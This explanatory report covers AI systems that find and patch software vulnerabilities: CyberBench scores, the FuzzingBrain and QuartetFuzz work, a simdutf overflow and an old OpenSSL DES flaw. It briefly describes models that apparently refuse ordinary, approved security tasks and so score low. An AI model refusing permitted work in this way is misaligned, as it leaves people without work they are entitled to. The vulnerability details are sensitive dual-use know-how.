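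Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests many later models on a similar task. It uses recent flaws from OSS-Fuzz, with 60 tasks that require a POV and 56 that require a patch, and runs every model in the same simple agent. On 5 November 2026, a model called Wonder led with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.9%. The small model MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% and cost about five cents per task, while Wonder cost $3.66.

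Vals AI counts a provider's refusal to answer as a failure on CyberBench, so a low score does not always mean low ability. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% in its ordinary version and 74.6% in one labelled "CVP", apparently a version for approved security work. GPT-6 Astra came 45th of 48 with 41.1%, and its runs lasted about four minutes on average, which suggests many refusals. For a system like FuzzingBrain, which depends on commercial models, access to versions that allow security work can now matter as much as the models' ability.

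### Whether fuzzers still add anything

In OpenSSF's larger test, with 304 vulnerabilities, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 found 244 and a fuzzer alone found 80. The fuzzer found only 6 that the agent had missed. In V2, the Global Fuzzer was the first to reach 21 of the 36 flaws, but V2 still found 35 without it, though it took longer. These results suggest that general-purpose fuzzing mostly saves time and model costs.

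A specialised fuzzer can add much more. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), from Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, compares two tools that regularly test V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines, and BigSleep uses language models to review new code. From April to September 2026, BigSleep filed more reports (441 against 316), but Fuzzilli filed more that were classed as vulnerabilities (178 against 95). After removing duplicates and reports that had not led to a fix, Groß counted 45 vulnerabilities from BigSleep and 37 from Fuzzilli.

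Only 25% of the specific bugs were found by both tools. That figure is probably too low, since developers may fix a bug one tool reported before the other tool reaches it. Groß therefore also tested whether each tool could have found vulnerabilities reported since 2023, and estimated the overlap at about 60%. Even then, a large share of the bugs could be found by only one tool, and Groß recommends using both. The comparison does not show which tool is cheaper per bug, because Google had not tuned either system for cost.

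## What has the team found in real software, and what has Huang said about attackers and defenders?

Since the contest, Huang's team has reported dozens of previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and maintainers have fixed many of them. The exact total is unclear because the team has published several overlapping counts. Huang and the team have described how well language models find and repair flaws, but Huang has made no known public statement on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

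### Three overlapping counts

FuzzingBrain's home page, *LLM-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patching*, lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, a total that a later FuzzingBrain update dates to February 2026. Two papers from May 2026 give smaller counts. Sheng and colleagues list 41 flaws found with FuzzingBrain V2. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists 42 reports from QuartetFuzz, a system that writes new harnesses.

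| Count | Total | Projects | Response from maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project website | 62 flaws | 26 | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| FuzzingBrain V2 paper | 41 flaws | 19 | 26 confirmed, 23 fixed |
| QuartetFuzz paper | 42 reports | 23 | 20 fixed, 9 more confirmed, 2 rejected, 11 awaiting review |

Adding these totals together would count some flaws two or three times. Seven projects appear in both papers, and one flaw in the Unicode library simdutf appears in both papers and on the website.

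The V2 paper's figures also conflict. Its abstract gives 29 flaws in 12 projects, all fixed, but its introduction, results table and conclusion give 41 flaws in 19 projects. The table lists only 23 fixes, so the abstract's 29 fixed flaws can't be a subset of the table's 41. The table is the better source because it gives the outcome for each project.

The website's total may be slightly too high. FuzzingBrain's list of findings by project includes one report for BlueZ, the Linux Bluetooth software, and one for the web server Mongoose that closely match the two reports listed in the QuartetFuzz paper as rejected by maintainers. The website is also inconsistent about how the team found the 62 flaws. According to the home page, AI-generated harnesses found bugs in all 26 projects, but according to the later update, most of the flaws came from auditing harnesses already in OSS-Fuzz.

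Sheng and colleagues do not name the six zero-days from the AIxCC final in the abstract of their competition paper, nor does the team name them in its blog post about the contest. It is unclear whether the website's 62 include them.

All these counts use a broad definition of a vulnerability. The V2 paper defines one as any place in the code where some input reliably causes a crash that a sanitizer detects. Some of these bugs would let an attacker do little more than stop a program. V2's most common findings were the use of a null pointer (7), writing past the end of a buffer (6), memory leaks (5) and denial of service (5).

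The team did not ask for CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities, because it reported its work with open-source projects to DARPA for verification. Some maintainers requested them anyway. Two flaws in the image-processing program ImageMagick received the identifiers CVE-2026-23874 and CVE-2026-23952.

### A Unicode library that wrote before it checked

One of V2's findings shows how a flaw can survive years of fuzzing. The V2 paper calls the software "Project A", but the flaw it describes matches the simdutf flaw on the project website. The simdutf library converts text between Unicode formats, including from UTF-16 to UTF-8. UTF-16 uses at least two bytes per character, while UTF-8 uses one byte for an ordinary English letter.

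The ordinary conversion function assumes that the output buffer is large enough. A second version, with `_safe` in its name, lets the caller specify the buffer's size and is supposed to stop when the buffer is full. But its shortcut for plain English text wrote the output before checking the remaining space. If the shortcut converts 16 letters at a time and the buffer has room for only 10 more, the function writes all 16, and the last 6 go into memory that belongs to something else.

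The existing OSS-Fuzz harness tested only the ordinary function and always gave it plenty of space, so fuzzing with it could not have exposed the flaw. V2 prioritized the `_safe` functions because such wrappers often hide unusual cases. It then generated a harness that supplied very small buffers and confirmed the overflow within 12 minutes. According to Sheng and colleagues, the maintainers fixed the flaw within a week and sent a letter of thanks. The project website lists the fix in simdutf version 7.7.2.

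### How a bad harness wastes maintainers' time

A new harness can expose new flaws, but it can also produce false alarms. Suppose a programmer has repaired the invented `read_name` function so that it rejects any name longer than 16 bytes. A faulty harness always passes the function a file length of 100 bytes. The fuzzer then supplies only five bytes, the first of which gives the name's length as 10 bytes. Both length checks pass, and `memcpy` reads beyond the five bytes that exist. AddressSanitizer reports an error inside `read_name`, even though the mistake is in the harness.

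A maintainer who receives this report has to work out why a crash that looks genuine isn't a real bug. Language models make the problem worse because they can produce harnesses much faster than maintainers can check the results. Sheng and colleagues cite an earlier tool for which about 94% of crashes came from misuse of the library.

The team contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated harnesses and bug reports. It reports that 58% never answered, 24% were receptive and 10% refused outright. The maintainers who replied were mainly concerned about trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many false reports. Some of those who didn't answer may have objected, but others may have been too busy.

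### The four principles

QuartetFuzz takes its name from four conditions that a harness must meet before its crashes count as evidence:

1. **The harness's own code must be correct.** If the library calls for each input run safely in a fresh process, the harness must also run safely when it handles those inputs one after another. This exposes mistakes such as leftover data from an earlier input.
2. **The harness must follow the library's rules.** It has to make calls in a permitted order, pass valid arguments and release what it has used.
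3. **The harness must respect the library's security boundary.** A correct harness that uses only the library's public functions should be able to cause the same crash in the same place. Otherwise, the crash may depend on skipping checks that real users cannot skip.
4. **The harness must test something worth testing.** The function that receives the fuzzer's bytes must lead to the intended code and to operations that could cause memory errors.

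Experienced programmers break the first two rules too. In a harness for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, one missing character made the code read the address of a variable instead of the fuzzer's input. Adding the character increased the amount of code tested 29-fold. A harness for the graphics library Cairo called two PDF functions on an ordinary image, which put the library into an error state and made it skip the drawing code the harness was meant to test.

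QuartetFuzz works through the principles in reverse order, because there is little point in perfecting a harness that tests the wrong function. The first agent looks for 5 to 10 features in a project and keeps the five with the highest danger scores. The score for a function *f* is

danger(*f*) = Σ unsafe(*g*) / *d*(*f*, *g*)

where the sum covers every function *g* that *f* can reach within 20 calls, unsafe(*g*) is the number of risky memory operations in *g*, and *d*(*f*, *g*) is the number of calls between them. A function with six risky operations one call away and four more two calls away would score 6/1 + 4/2 = 8. The division favours nearby operations, which a fuzzer is more likely to reach.

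A second agent studies how to use the chosen functions by reading the library's documentation and existing programs that call the library. It must give a file and line number for every rule it records. A third agent writes the harness, then tries to break it with inputs aimed at the mistakes the agent considers most likely. A debugger shows whether each input reached the intended function, and sanitizers show whether the harness crashed.

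This research helped expose a flaw in ICU, another Unicode library. The second agent noted that ICU's clean-up code released five pieces of memory. If the setup of an object failed early, ICU had not yet recorded where those pieces were, so the clean-up code tried to release memory at meaningless addresses. The resulting harness triggered the bug, and the maintainers fixed it.

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that no program can check the four principles exactly. QuartetFuzz approximates the first two with 16 smaller checks and the other two with an analysis of function calls. It still relies on a model to determine whether a crash is the fault of the harness or the library.

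The checks seem to help. On 100 test cases, QuartetFuzz produced 96 working harnesses, compared with 64 for Google's OSS-Fuzz-Gen and 74 for the academic system PromeFuzz. Its harnesses reached an average of 17.7% of the code, the same as harnesses written by people. When the researchers had QuartetFuzz skip studying the library's rules, it produced 83 working harnesses. A model given the principles as a checklist, with only basic tools for reading and building code, produced at most 79.

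### An old flaw in OpenSSL

The team also used QuartetFuzz to check 586 harnesses already running in OSS-Fuzz, across 70 projects, and found 53 violations of the first two principles. Maintainers had confirmed 45 and fixed 35 by the time of the paper. The audit cost about $720.

One faulty harness belonged to OpenSSL, a library that many programs use to encrypt internet traffic. The harness made its encryption calls in the wrong order, so it never used the code as a real program would. After the team corrected the order, it exposed an error in OpenSSL's implementation of DES, an encryption method from the 1970s. The code read past the end of a block of temporary memory. Such an over-read can crash a program or sometimes reveal private data, though it doesn't overwrite anything.

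Sheng and colleagues say the bug had been in the code for more than 25 years and that OpenSSL has fixed it. They themselves estimated its severity at 7.5 out of 10, and they do not report that anyone had used it in an attack. Repairing the harness mattered more than adding fuzzing time, because the old harness could have run indefinitely without testing the correct sequence of calls. The team counts this flaw separately from QuartetFuzz's 42 reports.

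### How reliable the new reports are

To look for new flaws, the team had QuartetFuzz write 115 harnesses for 23 projects. The team chose the projects in advance, so the results did not affect the selection. Ten-minute test runs and inputs designed to break the harnesses produced 81 crashes. QuartetFuzz attributed 44 to the harnesses, which it repaired, and the team reported the other 37. The team found five more flaws in four of the projects by using the first FuzzingBrain's method to write better starting inputs. The models cost about $800 in total.

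Maintainers had rejected 2 of the 42 reports, which the team presents as a false-positive rate of 4.8%. That figure may rise, since 11 reports were still awaiting review. Among the 31 reviewed reports, the rate was 6.5%. The team also compares its 4.8% with much higher rates for earlier tools, but some of those rates describe crashes before any filtering. At that stage, more than half of QuartetFuzz's own crashes were false, though it caught most of these before they reached a maintainer.

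Maintainers' responses depended heavily on whether the team already had a relationship with the project or a request from its sponsor. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed 22 of the 24 reports in that group and rejected the other 2. Of the 18 reports sent to other projects, they had fixed or confirmed 7, and the other 11 were awaiting review. Sheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to slow responses, which is plausible because they found a similar number of bugs per project in both groups.

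Besides accepting fixes, OpenSSL adopted the team's rewritten harness for its QUIC server, and PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, turned the crashing inputs into permanent tests. An unnamed sponsor reviewed the bugs from the first group of projects and paid the team a $120,000 bounty.

### What Huang and the team have said

Huang's known public statements on AI and security were all made jointly with students or other colleagues. In slides for DEF CON in August 2025, Huang, Sheng and colleagues wrote that language models were "already super good at discovering and patching code vulnerabilities". They called the pace of improvement "dramatic", but warned that it was very hard to build a reliable system around the models. Most of FuzzingBrain's scored patches in the final were wrong, which fits the warning better than the praise for patching.

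In the same slides, the team called for stronger ways to check patches, because current checks consist only of known POVs and functional tests, which an incomplete patch can pass. The team also wanted future systems to handle code without a harness and flaws in a program's logic. QuartetFuzz has since addressed the lack of harnesses, but logic flaws often cause no crash for a sanitizer to detect.

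In their September 2025 blog post, Sheng and colleagues predicted that analysis with language models would "play an increasingly crucial role in defending against emerging threats". They suggested using their techniques to monitor software while it runs. The post doesn't discuss how attackers might use the same techniques.

By March 2026, the emphasis had moved to repair. In the patching study that Huang co-wrote, Xu and colleagues argued that finding flaws was increasingly automated but repair "remains the dominant bottleneck", partly because a patch has to fit into a large codebase that is still changing. They added that language models had begun to ease the problem.

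Figures from another campaign support the point about repair. Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 had a proposed fix that was still open. The total includes reports that reviewers later closed, so not all of them needed a fix. Still, some of the delay comes after someone has written a patch, when a maintainer has to review it. A better patching model would reduce that delay only if maintainers trusted its work.

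### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

None of these statements addresses whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more. The closest is a short passage on ethics in the QuartetFuzz paper, which Huang co-wrote. Sheng and colleagues list three risks: helping attackers, leaking details before a flaw is fixed, and creating extra work for maintainers. They argue that their system favours defenders because it needs an advanced model, the program's source code and a project in the OSS-Fuzz format. They also withhold details of unfixed flaws and have not published a collection of working attacks. Their argument is about one tool, so it does not show what Huang thinks about AI and security in general.

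The argument is also weak for open-source software, because attackers can get the source code and the OSS-Fuzz files as easily as defenders can. In *Managing Mythos*, an expert at Washington University in St. Louis makes a stronger case for defenders, though it is based on their advantages and not on measurements of attacks. AI models can search for weaknesses on a scale no individual could match, but exploiting a weakness still takes access, time and skill, and defenders know their own systems better. That advantage is smaller when the target's code is public, and it would shrink further if models could also carry out the attack. The team's released code could help either side, since a crashing input can help a maintainer write a patch or help an attacker start developing an exploit. Keeping the code private would probably not have prevented this, because general coding agents can now find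 many of the same flaws for a few dollars each. Defenders still have to get a fix accepted and installed before an attacker uses the flaw.
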